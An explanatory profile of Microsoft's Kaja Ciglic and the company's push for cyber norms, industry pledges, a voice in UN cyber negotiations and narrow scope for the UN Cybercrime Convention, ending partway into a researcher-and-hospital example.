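# Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft on cyber norms and international AI governance

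## Kaja Ciglic's work and Microsoft's proposals for rules in cyberspace

Kaja Ciglic is a senior director of digital diplomacy at Microsoft, where she heads the Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy team. The team works on rules for how states act in cyberspace, including whether a government may break into another country's power grid, plant a hidden flaw in commercial software, or tolerate criminals on its soil who attack foreign hospitals. Only states can settle these questions, but Microsoft has tried to influence the answers since 2014, and Ciglic has been involved since the effort's first paper. More recently, the team has also begun working on AI in national security.

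### Career

Ciglic came to cyber norms through public affairs. She holds a bachelor's degree in international relations and history and a master's in European politics, both from the London School of Economics. According to *Kaja Ciglic*, a biography from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, she then worked for the consultancy APCO Worldwide. As a director in Brussels, she ran pan-European campaigns and dealt with clients' regulatory and antitrust problems. She later headed the firm's technology practice in Seattle.

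Her early work at Microsoft was closer to engineering policy. The International Telecommunication Union's biography, *Kaja Ciglic*, lists her as a senior cybersecurity strategist working on the protection of critical infrastructure. By December 2017 she was a director of government cybersecurity policy and strategy, and by August 2021 she was signing posts on Microsoft's policy blog as senior director for digital diplomacy. She still had that title in March 2026, in an interview published as Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI is speeding up nation-state cyber programs* (2026) listed her as senior director of cybersecurity policy and diplomacy, which seems to be the same job under the team's name. Her colleague Nemanja Malisevic, who holds the same rank, was interviewed alongside her in March. Several of the company's best-known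 lines on cyber diplomacy come from him or from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and are easily misattributed to Ciglic.

### Treaties, norms and pledges

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A state that breaks one violates international law, and the injured state may demand reparation or take countermeasures. A norm, as UN diplomats use the word, is a voluntary expectation of how states should behave. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, so other governments can respond only politically, through criticism, diplomatic pressure, or sanctions that they were free to impose anyway. A company pledge places no duty on states. The firms that sign it make promises about their own products and conduct, and a firm that breaks those promises mostly risks its reputation.

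Microsoft began by proposing six norms for states in *International Cybersecurity Norms* (McKay, Neutze and colleagues, 2014), to which Ciglic contributed. States should not plant backdoors in commercial products. They should report software flaws to the vendor instead of hoarding them. Any cyberweapons they build should be limited, precise and impossible for others to reuse, and states should keep them from spreading. They should avoid operations that cause mass harm, and they should help private companies recover from attacks. The worry about precision was based on a recent case, in which Stuxnet, malware aimed at a single site, ended up on more than 100,000 systems in over 100 countries.

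Microsoft hoped that governments would first accept such norms as political commitments, and that some would over time become customary law, the binding rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. In a foreword to the paper, the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger conceded that states might endorse the norms without following them, that smaller countries might not want to give up a cheap weapon against stronger ones, and that violators might face no consequences. But he argued that norms would at least put violators on notice. Microsoft also gains when governments report flaws to it, because they are doing some of its security work, though its customers benefit as well.

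Seven months later, in July 2015, governments agreed on eleven norms of their own through a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), one in a series of small groups of states that drafted the UN's cyber norms. Three of the norms are that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts online, which diplomats call due diligence, should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, and should encourage the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities. The group's twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, also confirmed that existing international law applies in cyberspace.

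The next GGE ended in June 2017 without a report because its members disagreed over how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. Cuba openly objected that language on these subjects would legitimise military action in cyberspace. In *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention*, Ciglic (2017) wrote that the UN process had hit a "dead end", but most of her criticism was of the norms that states had already accepted. She argued that nobody had settled what counts as malicious activity, so a state could carry on as before and leave the others without recourse. She also blamed the other states, saying that governments with sufficient evidence of an attack often kept quiet to protect relations elsewhere, and that other governments took the silence as permission.

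Since then, one of her main themes has been what should follow a breach. In April 2026 she told Help Net Security that "deterrence in cyberspace will not come from louder condemnations". She proposed economic or diplomatic pressure that lasts until the attackers verifiably leave the networks they have entered and eases when they show restraint. She also suggested that the United States designate countries that shelter ransomware gangs as "state sponsors of cybercrime", as it does with state sponsors of terrorism. This is a better answer to Ischinger's worry than his own, but it still depends on governments choosing to act, which she had said in 2017 they often do not do.

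### The Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft made its most ambitious proposal, a Digital Geneva Convention, four months before the GGE collapsed. Brad Smith presented it in February 2017 at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco, and set it out in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime. Smith argued that states were now attacking civilians in peacetime, through cables, data centres and laptops that are mostly privately owned, and that no comparable treaty covered such attacks.

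Microsoft's *Creating a Digital Geneva Convention*, a policy paper, lists ten clauses for a "legally binding agreement". Six of them are the 2014 norms again, with little change. The four additions would have states refrain from:

- attacking systems on which people's safety depends, such as hospitals and electricity companies;
- attacking systems whose loss would damage the world economy, cloud services among them;
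- hacking the accounts of journalists and private citizens involved in elections;
- stealing trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage.

China and the United States had already promised each other the last of these in September 2015, and Smith took their deal as evidence that rivals could agree. Under the older, looser clauses, states would "exercise restraint" in developing cyberweapons and "limit" their offensive operations, so a government could ratify the whole text and keep its cyberweapons.

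Smith also wanted an independent body to handle attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine an attack and publish the evidence against the state responsible. Technology companies would act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland", defending customers everywhere and helping no one to attack.

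Ciglic's essay of December 2017 defends this plan but sets a much slower timetable. Smith had written in February that the time had come for governments to adopt the convention. Ciglic made the treaty the last of four stages. Governments would first clarify what the existing norms mean, then add a few where protection for civilians is thin, and then follow and enforce them until they became customary law. Most experts, she wrote, expected the final stage to take decades. On attribution, she asked only for better efforts and did not describe Smith's proposed new body.

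There were good reasons for caution. The states with the strongest cyber forces have the most to lose from a binding rule, and they have no good way of checking whether rivals keep it. Ciglic observed that cyber arsenals are "clandestine and intangible". Nobody can count another government's stock of undisclosed software flaws the way an IAEA inspector can measure uranium. Governments have not become more willing to accept restraint since. In its annual report for 2026, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the industry coalition that Microsoft helped to found, observed that many national strategies had recently moved towards offence.

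A new treaty might also unsettle existing law. Microsoft's position is that international law already applies online, but if it campaigns for new rules, a state accused of breaking the law can reply that the old rules must have left a gap. Once drafting begins, every government may also push for its own terms. Ciglic said in Microsoft's March 2026 interview that Western governments use "cyberspace" to mean the infrastructure of the internet, whereas Russia and China speak of "information security" and include the content that people share, so talks about cyber regulation turn into talks about free speech. Her 2017 essay specified a convention without restrictions on content, but a company cannot hold the drafters to that. According to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have already proposed a new UN treaty on the security of information technology that would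 give governments sweeping powers over the internet. The treaty's supporters argue that only binding obligations can meet the threat, which is close to what Smith told the RSA Conference.

It is also odd for a company to draw up duties for states. An analysis from DiploFoundation, a diplomacy training organisation, which the USC Center on Public Diplomacy republished, said such a step would have been unthinkable two years earlier. Its author thought that any arrangement could succeed or fail on its neutrality, and that forensic work good enough for a company's clients would need to be stronger before anyone used it to shame a government. The convention seems to survive this objection as a proposal, since governments could ignore it and the 2014 paper had expressly left treaty-making to them. The attribution body is harder to defend, because Microsoft would be supplying evidence about attacks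 on its own products while selling to some of the governments concerned.

Microsoft shifted its emphasis towards norms within the year. In April, Smith (2017) had already written that the convention would take time. On 1 December, Microsoft published a post whose title described norms as a "valid and timely option" for making progress towards the convention.

### The Tech Accord and the Paris Call

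The "digital Switzerland", the part of Smith's plan that needed no government, moved fastest. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a law journal comment, had called it perhaps the most likely part to succeed, because companies can set standards for themselves more quickly than states can agree on them. In November 2017, Smith urged technology companies to promise that they would "not help any government attack anyone anywhere" (CyberScoop, 2017).

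Thirty-four companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord on 17 April 2018, according to National Law Review's *Tech & Security Companies Sign Cybersecurity Tech Accord* (2018), with Cisco, Dell and Facebook among them. It has four principles:

- strong defence, meaning equal protection for all users and customers wherever they are;
- no offence, a refusal to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises";
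- capacity building, or helping users and developers to protect themselves;
- collective response, which covers joint work on threats and vulnerabilities.

The accord's second principle is narrower than what Smith had asked for. It covers only the innocent, rather than "anyone anywhere," and each company decides who counts as innocent. The accord sets no penalty for signatories that break its principles.

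In *The future of cyberspace*, an essay from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Ciglic and Hering called the accord's principles a "badge of honor" that marks which behaviour should be out of bounds. They wrote that governments must also agree to limit their own actions, even where that goes against their immediate interests. The coalition had over 140 members by then, so most of its growth came in its first two years or so. Its 2026 report lists 150, while Ciglic and Microsoft speak of more than 160, perhaps because they include past members. Sixty per cent of members come from North America and 5 per cent from the Asia-Pacific region, a small share for a pledge to protect customers everywhere.

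The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. It involved states again, but didn't require them to ratify anything. Governments, companies and civil society groups all sign the same nine principles: protect individuals and infrastructure, protect the internet's public core, defend elections, prevent the theft of intellectual property, stop malicious tools from spreading, secure products throughout their life, promote basic cyber hygiene, keep private companies from hacking back at their attackers, and strengthen international norms. More than 1,200 supporters have signed, including 80 states and over 700 companies, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*. The United States did not join until 2021, when it signed together with the European Union. Russia, China, Iran and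 North Korea, the four governments that the Tech Accord names among the most active sponsors of cyberattacks, did not join.

Only Microsoft's position on the Paris Call is on record. In the March 2026 interview, Malisevic presented the Call as the company's response to the stalled UN talks of 2017 and said that Microsoft helped to launch it. Ciglic did not discuss it.

### Cyber mercenaries and the Pall Mall Process

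Ciglic has said much more about cyber mercenaries, firms that sell the means of breaking into other people's devices. Her comments on them show how she expects promises by companies and rules for states to work together. In GZERO Media's *Why snooping in your private life is big business*, she described them as private enterprises whose products let customers break into a person's or an organisation's account. The usual example is spyware used against journalists and dissidents. In Microsoft's interview, she added that the flaws these firms exploit can also be used to attack water and power utilities.

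The companies' part of the remedy dates from March 2023, when members of the Tech Accord published five principles against the cyber mercenary trade. They promised to act against mercenaries' use of their products, work against the market, educate customers, keep their products secure, and set up proper channels for lawful government requests. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber mercenaries*, a later update, acknowledges that such efforts have not slowed the market's growth. It also provides for "responsible, risk-based use" of AI-enabled offensive capabilities, subject to safeguards. That may mean only security testing, but the phrase is awkward for a coalition whose principles include "no offense".

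A pledge of this kind can deny mercenaries some infrastructure and fix some of the vulnerabilities they exploit, but it cannot constrain their customers, who are often governments. Ciglic therefore also wants governments to agree on regulation. She says Microsoft actively supports the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in London in February 2024. The participants recognised a need for "legitimate and responsible" use of intrusion tools in their founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024). They accept a lawful market and try to curb its abuses, whereas the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2023) defined mercenaries as firms whose tools give clients access "in ways that violate human rights".

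States that support the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which is voluntary, agree to consider the risk of internal repression before they license an export, to assess the vendors they buy from, and to put their own use of the tools under independent review. In the consultation, the Tech Accord had asked for truly independent oversight bodies, which the Code includes. It had also asked for a standard format for governments to share information. On reporting about oversight, states agreed only to explore opportunities, a phrase that recurs throughout the document.

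Panagiotopoulos (2026) reported in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* that twenty-seven countries have signed. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, do not take part. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told him that the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs was more positive, because the drafting had started debates inside governments that had never held them before. The results so far favour the sceptics, although a year is a short time to judge export controls. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which supports the process, cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any signatory state. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of them,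 including France, Germany and the United States.

On 11 November 2026, fourteen governments added guidelines for commercial hacking firms. Sellers should vet their customers, watch for abuse, and halt sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure has to come from governments as buyers and export licensers, and many of those governments want the product. The United States backed the guidelines, but human rights groups told Starks (2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*) that they fall short.

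Ciglic judges a norm by whether violators reliably face consequences, and the Pall Mall texts do not yet meet that test. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, wants states to work towards a binding and enforceable framework instead. Paulus doubts that states would accept even a voluntary accountability mechanism, because many governments, especially those with less well-funded militaries and intelligence agencies, regard these tools as important to their national security.

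## Whether companies should have a say in UN cyber negotiations

Governments negotiate many of their rules for cyberspace at the UN, and Microsoft wants to take part. It asks for "a voice, not a vote", a phrase that Malisevic credited to Brad Smith in Microsoft's March 2026 interview. Ciglic also used the phrase at a UN forum in July 2025, where she complained that states block Microsoft every time it applies to join the UN's talks on cyber norms.

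### The argument for a voice

Private companies own and run most of cyberspace. They are also often the victims of attacks, so they hold much of the evidence of how the attackers got in. Microsoft (2022) made both points in a written submission to the UN, arguing that governments could hardly consult outsiders meaningfully while leaving out the firms that maintain the systems.

Ciglic bases her version of the argument on scale. According to Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C5* (2025), a record of the July 2025 session, she said that Microsoft sees close to 600 million identity attacks a day, meaning attempts to get into people's accounts. Few governments can see that much. Malisevic concludes only that states should hear from experienced people outside government before making the decision themselves. Microsoft accepts that only a state can propose a treaty or ask for a change of wording.

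Microsoft loses little by giving up the vote, though. The UN's recent cyber forums work by consensus, so a state's real power is to hold up a whole text until the others drop a sentence. Microsoft isn't asking for that power either, but a participant can change a text without voting by explaining at the right moment why a clause won't work. The case for granting Microsoft the influence it is asking for depends on whether governments learn something they would otherwise miss.

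Companies should probably have a say in UN cyber negotiations at times. In 2022, Microsoft urged UN delegates to discuss threats to undersea cables and satellites, citing a recent attack on the KA-SAT satellite network that had effects across borders. States have since raised both subjects, according to Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*. They may well have done so without Microsoft, but it was useful to hear about these threats early.

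Ciglic's most detailed example comes from the United States. In Microsoft's *Multistakeholder cooperation to protect water sector from growing threats* (2023), she announced a report by the company and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a policy group, based on roundtables about protecting water systems. The report came out within weeks of attacks on water utilities in Pennsylvania and Texas. The country has more than 100,000 water and wastewater utilities, and many of the small ones have little money for security. The Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part in the roundtables, along with people from the water industry. The report makes separate recommendations for legislators, agencies, regulators and utilities, and Microsoft also helped to start a pilot programme that coaches smaller utilities. A foreign ministry would have good reason to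 want to know what came out of such meetings before it negotiated a rule on critical infrastructure, but any government can keep Microsoft out of the negotiations at the UN.

### How one objection keeps a company out

The first Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on cyber security began in 2019 and was open to all 193 UN member states, unlike the small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *UN Open Ended Working Group adopts final report by consensus* records that the group adopted its report by consensus on 12 March 2021. Microsoft's *UN makes critical progress on cybersecurity* welcomed the result and praised the group for being more open to outside organisations than earlier UN talks. The company regretted that the report barely mentioned human rights and left out international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

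On 30 August 2021, Ciglic published *The next chapter of cyber diplomacy at the United Nations beckons* on Microsoft's policy blog. The CyberWire, apparently referring to this post, reported that Microsoft wanted states to start enforcing the norms they had agreed and a permanent body with a large role for the private sector. That December, Ciglic moderated a session at the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum. The session ended with an appeal to companies and civil society to take part in the second OEWG, which was about to begin (IGF's *The Next Chapter of UN Cyber Dialogues* (2021)).

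The second group had no duty to let companies take part. Its founding resolution, quoted in a brief by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), said only that the group "may decide to interact, as appropriate" with businesses, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and academics. Their access depended on the modalities, the procedural rules on who may attend and speak.

Under those rules, an NGO that already has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) may attend public meetings, but a company like Microsoft has no such status and has to apply for accreditation. States then consider applicants on a "non-objection" basis, so one government that objects and will not change its mind can keep an applicant out, however many others want to hear from it.

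In 2022, states used this procedure to exclude Microsoft and 31 other organisations, more than a third of the applicants without ECOSOC status. Microsoft complained that industry made up a disproportionate share of those excluded, and it suspected a political motive because most of the organisations came from a single UN regional group. SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* called the decision a major blow to the company, which had even opened an office at the UN in New York.

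Microsoft could still send written submissions after it was excluded, and the group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, held informal meetings with companies and civil society between the formal sessions. Yuliya Shlychkova of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told Digital Watch that she valued the informal meetings. But a blocked company can't address the formal sessions in which governments negotiate the text.

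In her next signed post, *Joining the Copenhagen Pledge* (2022), published two months after the July 2022 session, Ciglic announced that Microsoft had joined more than 110 other organisations in a Danish-led commitment to defend democracy and human rights online. She called for "new forums and spaces of engagement", and Microsoft joined a coalition on using technology to bring civil society into international discussions. She did not mention that states had just kept Microsoft out of the OEWG. The new forums may have been partly a way to get around that exclusion, but a pledge on democracy was unlikely to win over the governments responsible for it.

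### Ciglic's complaint and the Global Mechanism

On 10 July 2025, the day before the second OEWG adopted its final report, Ciglic spoke in Geneva at the WSIS Forum, the annual follow-up to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. Two UN officials on the panel had just described recent agreements as successes for multilateralism. Ciglic said that Microsoft was "a little bit less optimistic", because progress was often "very incremental" while threats grew worse by the day. She said that some governments break the due diligence norm by tolerating or working with criminals who attack other countries from their territory.

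Microsoft always applies to take part, she said, but is blocked "every single time", normally by one country, sometimes by two, and most recently by three. She wanted the OEWG's successor to borrow heavily from the UN Cybercrime Convention negotiations, which she thought had "really good modalities". Glen Prichard of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which had served as secretariat for those negotiations, told the same session that 155 states and 139 groups from civil society, universities and the private sector had taken part.

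Canada and Chile had also proposed, unsuccessfully, to change the rule that lets one state exclude an organisation. On 11 July 2025, states adopted the final report by consensus, according to the Stimson Center, and agreed to create the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber security. They promised to engage outside organisations in a "systematic, sustained and substantive manner". But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that a single state can still exclude an organisation by objecting, without giving a reason.

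The first round of accreditation went worse than the one in 2022. States blocked 50 of the 92 applicants. The chair spoke to the objecting governments, but none changed its position. Outside organisations still had an online dialogue with the chair on 17 July 2026, where APC (2026) gave a statement. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists another dialogue during the first substantive plenary a few days later.

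Microsoft's best chance of being heard may be in the Mechanism's two thematic groups, one on specific threats and the other on capacity building, which means helping countries improve their defences. The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Because they are informal, some delegations think they can hear from experts whom a state has kept out of the plenary. Others want the same rules in both. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026), in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, reported that Russia and a few supporters tried in March to reopen the states' agreement on participation in these groups. The model Ciglic recommended is also in trouble. The first meeting on putting the cybercrime treaty into effect deadlocked over rules of procedure, and Pavlova and her co-authors largely blamed Russia.

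Ciglic seems to be right about the pace, since five years of negotiation have not produced a great deal. RUSI's *UN Norms* similarly found that the OEWG's final report broke little new ground because states did not want to go beyond earlier agreements. The group did produce a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which more than 120 states have joined, and eight measures to build confidence between governments. Moliehi Makumane of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also pointed out at the WSIS session that states have been writing the voluntary norms into their national strategies.

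Letting Microsoft in may not have made much difference. Pavlova and colleagues reported that China had a paragraph removed from the final report. The paragraph suggested that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory, which was close to Ciglic's own complaint about governments that shelter criminals. Under a consensus rule, no speech by a company could have kept it in. Malisevic told Digital Watch that the rule lets a few states block progress, and this looks like a bigger obstacle than the absence of companies.

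### Microsoft's interests

Microsoft acknowledges that it gains from cyber diplomacy. In the Microsoft interview, Malisevic said that people use cyberspace more when they trust it, which helps the company do business. He said trust also matters because many of Microsoft's customers are governments. He added that competitors benefit too, "and that's okay".

This is a fair answer to the charge of hidden motives, but it doesn't make Microsoft neutral. Some of the proposals before the UN would affect the company directly. Pavlova and her co-authors think one aim of Russia's proposed information security treaty was to expose Western technology firms to more liability. Microsoft has good reasons besides profit to oppose that treaty. Governments routinely consult companies about laws that would affect them, but normally treat them as interested parties. Malisevic described Microsoft's work as "real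 diplomacy" for the benefit of the entire "cyber ecosystem", and to accept that description, governments would have to trust the company more than they would an interested party.

Microsoft's security record makes it harder to argue that the company should have a say. In its 2021 post on the first OEWG, Microsoft cited attacks by Hafnium, its name for a Chinese state-backed group, as a reason for governments to agree on rules. The post didn't mention that the group had broken in through flaws in Microsoft's own Exchange email servers. A company whose products had those flaws has an obvious reason to talk more about the attackers.

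Wout de Natris, who represented an Internet Governance Forum coalition on security standards, thought the discussion at the WSIS session focused too much on limiting the damage from attacks and too little on preventing them with secure products. He cited Microsoft, which he understood had adopted DNSSEC, a standard that helps computers detect forged internet addresses, only because the Dutch government negotiated for it. If so, the Dutch government used its bargaining power as a customer to secure a change that years of talks on state behaviour had not.

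Microsoft has accepted some responsibility. In her post on the water sector, Ciglic wrote that "industry needs to do more", though she immediately called for firmer limits on states too. In an earlier submission to the Australian government, Microsoft backed a proposed norm that developers should take reasonable steps to keep significant vulnerabilities out of their products. This would put a duty on Microsoft itself, although "reasonable" can be interpreted broadly.

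Microsoft's money and reach are more of a concern than the fact that nobody elected it, since plenty of UN member states don't hold free elections either and a company has no vote. Political scientists call someone who campaigns for a new standard of conduct a "norm entrepreneur", and Microsoft does this on a scale that few NGOs could afford. It helped to launch the Paris Call, then advised Australia that the UN should adopt three of the Call's principles as norms because they had such wide support. It also helped to create the Oxford Process, in which legal experts sign statements on how international law applies online, and then told the UN that those statements had informed the debate. Building support for an idea and then pointing to that support isn't improper, but a delegate may hear the same position from several sources without realising that Microsoft helped to set up more than one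 of them.

Microsoft also helps to pay for expert advice to the UN. UNIDIR's *Towards a regular institutional dialogue on international ICT security* (2024) lists ten governments and Microsoft as the funders of the institute's cyber security work. UNIDIR has given technical advice to the OEWG, so Microsoft was helping to fund one of the group's advisers while states kept Microsoft's own staff out. UNIDIR is autonomous, and nothing suggests that Microsoft shapes its findings.

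Campaigners may also present their reading of a rule as settled. Ciglic wrote in the water post that international law and UN norms make it "unambiguously clear" that civilian critical infrastructure is never an acceptable target, in peace or in war. Under the relevant UN norm, which is narrower, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure where doing so is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments still disagree about what the law requires of them online. Her reading would protect civilians better, but not all states have accepted it.

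These worries are also partly a reason to let Microsoft in. Malisevic said the company has to persuade governments to argue for its positions because it cannot propose wording itself. Much of that persuasion happens in private. EU Cyber Direct describes outside influence during the OEWG years as "real but invisible" and wants states to record the advice they use. If Microsoft made its case in a formal session, Russia and everyone else could at least hear it and respond.

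### The case for keeping the talks between governments

Russia and China want a state-centred system, which Pavlova and her co-authors see as a way to gain more control over the internet. A government can defend intergovernmental talks without sharing that aim. States will have to carry out whatever they agree, and they are responsible if they break international law. They also adopted the non-objection procedure by consensus, so a government that blocks Microsoft is using a right that all of them approved. Some delegations also argue that if the thematic groups admit experts whom the plenary has refused, other states may question the legitimacy of the groups' work.

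Poorer countries have a further reason to hesitate. The organisations best able to send experts to New York are mostly based in Europe and North America, and *Stronger together* (2023), Digital Watch's summary of an Internet Governance Forum session that year, described the groups that already take part as mainly Western. Wider access could give rich countries' companies more speaking time without helping a small delegation that has nobody free to follow the discussion. Microsoft argues that closed talks hurt small states too. It said in 2022 that countries with little capacity may miss out if companies share threat information only through bilateral arrangements. This seems right, but it supports sharing the information more widely, which Microsoft can do without a seat at the talks.

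The UN has let outsiders take part directly in other security talks, including those on small arms and on lethal autonomous weapons, according to a study for the Paris Call (2021). Demand for access also comes from outside the West. Shlychkova wanted the OEWG's successor to keep channels to companies open, and Martin Xie of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, told Digital Watch that technical advice should be heard "without political bias". Microsoft's supporters would have to accept that rules stopping one state from excluding Microsoft would also make it harder for a Western government to exclude Huawei.

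Requiring states to give reasons for their objections would be a smaller change. Each state could still object, but the others would learn whether it doubted an applicant's expertise or simply disliked the applicant's home country. Since the Global Mechanism also works by consensus, the states that now object without explanation would have to agree to the requirement.

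## What the UN Cybercrime Convention should cover

Russia's preference for the term "information security", which Ciglic called "really important" in Microsoft's interview, matters most when states write criminal law. Under a treaty that protects only infrastructure, the crime is breaking into a computer or stopping it from working, but if the treaty also protects information, a post can be a crime. A government that already imprisons people for insulting its leaders could then ask other countries to help it collect evidence against those people.

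Throughout the talks on the UN Cybercrime Convention, a binding treaty that Russia first proposed, governments argued over what it should cover. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia's 2016 draft was a convention on "combating cybercrime". By October 2017 Russia had changed this to "information crime", and in 2019 to "countering the use of ICT for criminal purposes" (ICT is information and communications technology). The 2019 wording covers any crime that involves a computer, as most now do, even if it doesn't harm one. According to Lawfare, Russia disliked the word "cybercrime" because it wanted to criminalise content. A 2023 draft of the convention still had "cybercrime" and the ICT wording side by side in square brackets.

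Ciglic also said such texts find support because many countries need practical help with security or development, so they "may agree to anything that looks like it could help them", even if it later harms free speech. She was talking about authoritarian proposals in general, but the remark partly fits this convention. States that join must create new police powers but need only "consider" giving one another technical assistance.

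It is less fair to a country like Indonesia. In *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, Agusman and Rosandry (2026) wrote that their country helped write the treaty and should ratify it before criminal syndicates outpace the law. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime also thinks many signatories see genuine opportunities in it.

### From the Russian resolution to Hanoi

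The UN General Assembly passed the Russian-sponsored resolution on 27 December 2019. Negotiations began in 2022, with two years to finish. Fair Observer reported that they stopped without agreement on 9 February 2024. Governments agreed on a text that August, and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. On 25 and 26 October 2025, 72 states signed it in Hanoi, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

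By 4 December 2026 the treaty had 96 signatories, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Three states have ratified so far, Qatar in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The Global Initiative had expected the forty ratifications to come quickly. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, thought they would probably take several years, which now looks more likely. Russia plans to ratify with reservations because it doesn't agree with every provision.

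Many countries already cooperate under an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia never signed. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

### What Microsoft asked for and what it got

Ciglic discussed the treaty's origins, scope and most disputed clauses in a 2023 podcast, Distilling Cyber Policy's *UN Cybercrime Convention with Kaja Ciglic*. Microsoft set out its detailed demands in submissions to the negotiators, which don't name an author. Ciglic may well have worked on them, but they are the company's positions and not statements by her. Axios' *Microsoft's pitch for the UN cybercrime treaty*, from August 2023, quotes Amy Hogan-Burney, then the company's associate general counsel for cybersecurity policy, who wrote that the treaty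 should not "provide an avenue for authoritarian states to criminalize online content".

Microsoft's main demand was that the treaty have a narrow scope. In *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, submitted in August 2023, it asked states to criminalise only offences that depend on computers, such as hacking, and to use the treaty's police powers only against crimes listed in the treaty. Its further submissions under the same title, in early and mid-2024, grew more pessimistic. In the last one, Microsoft wrote that "no outcome is better than a bad outcome" and that it could not support any state signing the draft as it stood.

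Microsoft got much of what it wanted on the list of crimes. The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), has eleven articles on offences. They cover hacking and related attacks, online forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. The list goes beyond crimes that need a computer, but it omits the offences of extremism and discrediting the authorities, which Russia had asked for.

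The convention gives police broader powers than Microsoft wanted. Article 23 requires states to be able to use most of these powers against any crime committed through a computer, and to collect electronic evidence of any crime. Article 35 requires them to cooperate in sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government can therefore make an offence qualify by raising its penalty. If it punishes insults to the president with five years in prison, it can ask another member for the emails of a writer accused of the offence, although that member may refuse. It can't use the convention to extradite the writer, because extradition covers only the offences the convention lists.

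Microsoft's other main demands had mixed results:

| Microsoft's demand | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use the word "cybercrime" | The treaty uses it but never defines it | Mostly met |
| Require criminal intent for hacking offences | Each state may add this to illegal access (Article 7) | Not met |
| Exempt security researchers | States may recognise their work, subject to national law (Article 53) | Not met |
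| Delete real-time surveillance | Articles 29 and 30 remain | Not met |
| Delete the power to make individuals explain how a system works | Article 28(4) remains, with a test of reasonableness | Not met |
| Let companies challenge data requests and tell users about them | No such right; states must make providers keep surveillance secret | Not met |
| Respect national data protection laws | No state has to send personal data in breach of its own law (Article 36) | Met |
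| Allow states to refuse requests that amount to persecution | States may refuse them (Articles 37 and 40) | Mostly met |
| Rule out extra protocols | States can negotiate them | Not met |

Many governments and campaigners wanted the same things as Microsoft, so the company may not have been responsible for the demands that were met. Ciglic later praised the procedural rules that gave the company access to the talks, but even with that access, it did not get most of what it asked for.

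Microsoft urged states to join the Budapest Convention instead, but some of its objections would also apply to that treaty. Meduza points out that Budapest, too, requires members to be able to intercept traffic in real time. Microsoft's argument about safeguards is stronger. Budapest refers to specific human rights treaties, while the UN text refers more vaguely to states' obligations under human rights law and leaves the details to each country. Microsoft had asked for the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination, but the article on safeguards includes only proportionality. Weaker safeguards matter more in a treaty that Iran and North Korea have signed.

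Microsoft also had reason to worry about Article 28(4), which lets the police order anyone who knows how a system works to give them the information they need for a search. It feared that a government could use this on an engineer visiting from abroad to get passwords without the employer's knowledge. The article's words "as is reasonable" may prevent that in a country with independent courts, but an engineer would be unwise to rely on them elsewhere.

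### A researcher and a hospital

Suppose a hospital's booking website has a flaw that lets anyone see another patient's file by changing a number in the web address. A security researcher suspects this and tries it without asking the hospital. The researcher opens one file to make sure, keeps no copy, and reports the flaw the same day.

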